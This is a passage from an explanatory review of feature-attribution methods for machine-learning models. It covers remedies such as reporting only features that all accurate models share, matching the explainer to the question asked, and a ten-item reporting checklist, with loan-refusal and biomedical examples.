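A model can satisfy such a penalty by becoming more linear. If training replaced 0.5·x1·x2 in the loan formula with 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2, every explainer that measures contributions from the all-zero baseline would return (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). The applicant would still score 0.9, but someone with a steady income, a long credit history and high debt would score 0.65 instead of 0.4. If such people often fail to repay, the explainers would agree but the lender would make more bad loans. If they don't, the simpler model is better, and the lender could have chosen it without the penalty.

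### Reporting what all good models share

When many models are equally accurate, a cautious analyst could report only the features that matter in all of them. Spieker and colleagues found that most of their pairs of accurate models shared a top feature, which is indirect evidence about this approach.

Even when two models had the same top feature, changing it sometimes moved their predictions in opposite directions. This happened in 1% to 2% of cases for house prices and about 14% for wine quality. It would therefore be safer to report that all the wine models rely on a feature than to report that it raises the rating.

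The accurate models were also similar in type. All the accurate house-price models were boosted tree ensembles, and all the accurate wine models were tree-based, so their agreement may partly reflect how tree-based models work.

This remedy suits a scientist who wants to learn about wine, but not a refused loan applicant, who needs an explanation of the particular model the lender used. Suppose that model is g = 11·x1 − 10·x2, where x2 copies x1 in the data, and an equally accurate model uses only x1. A report limited to the features both models use would leave out x2, even though the lender's model used it. The rules on refusal notices forbid leaving out a principal reason.

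### Matching the explainer to the question

The most direct remedy is to choose the calculation after stating the question. For income in the loan model, the choices look like this:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far would this applicant's score fall without a steady income? | Occlusion | 0.5 |
| What is income's share of the gap between her and the empty baseline? | Shapley value with that baseline | 0.25 |
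| Would a steady income alone help someone who has none of the three features? | Run the model on the changed application | No, the score stays at 0.1 |

Han and colleagues' life-expectancy experiment supports this approach, because the explainers that did best were those whose neighbourhood resembled the test. Bilodeau and colleagues' results support it more weakly. Explainers that depend only on the model's behaviour near the input were sometimes much better at questions about small changes, but often they weren't, and it was impossible to tell from the attribution which case applied.

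Matching also requires a specific enough question. "Why was I refused?" could mean any of the three questions in the table, and Shanklin and colleagues found that the purpose of a refusal notice doesn't fully settle which.

### The ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey's survey, from July 2026, proposes that anyone who publishes attributions should report ten things:

- About the question: the model and the exact output explained, what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed, and the baseline.
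- About the method: the value function or perturbation distribution, the path or sampling design, the axioms that the explainer satisfies, and the number of samples, random seeds and approximation error.
- About the evidence: the result of a randomisation test, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

Such details would show, for example, what kernel width the LIME-LLM comparison really used, or which version of SHAP a study ran.

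Sarpong and Commey give examples of how to complete the checklist, but they don't test whether it prevents mistakes. A developer could complete all ten items and still choose a faithfulness metric that repeats the explainer's calculation. Developers can also deliberately make attributions misleading, so a reader with reason to distrust them needs access to the model as well as the report.

Sarpong and Commey describe an emerging preference in biomedicine for explainers that satisfy the completeness axiom, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A hospital has good reason to follow this preference when it wants to divide a patient's risk score among the factors that produced it. But Bilodeau and colleagues showed that using the resulting attributions to predict which change would lower the risk can be no better than guessing.
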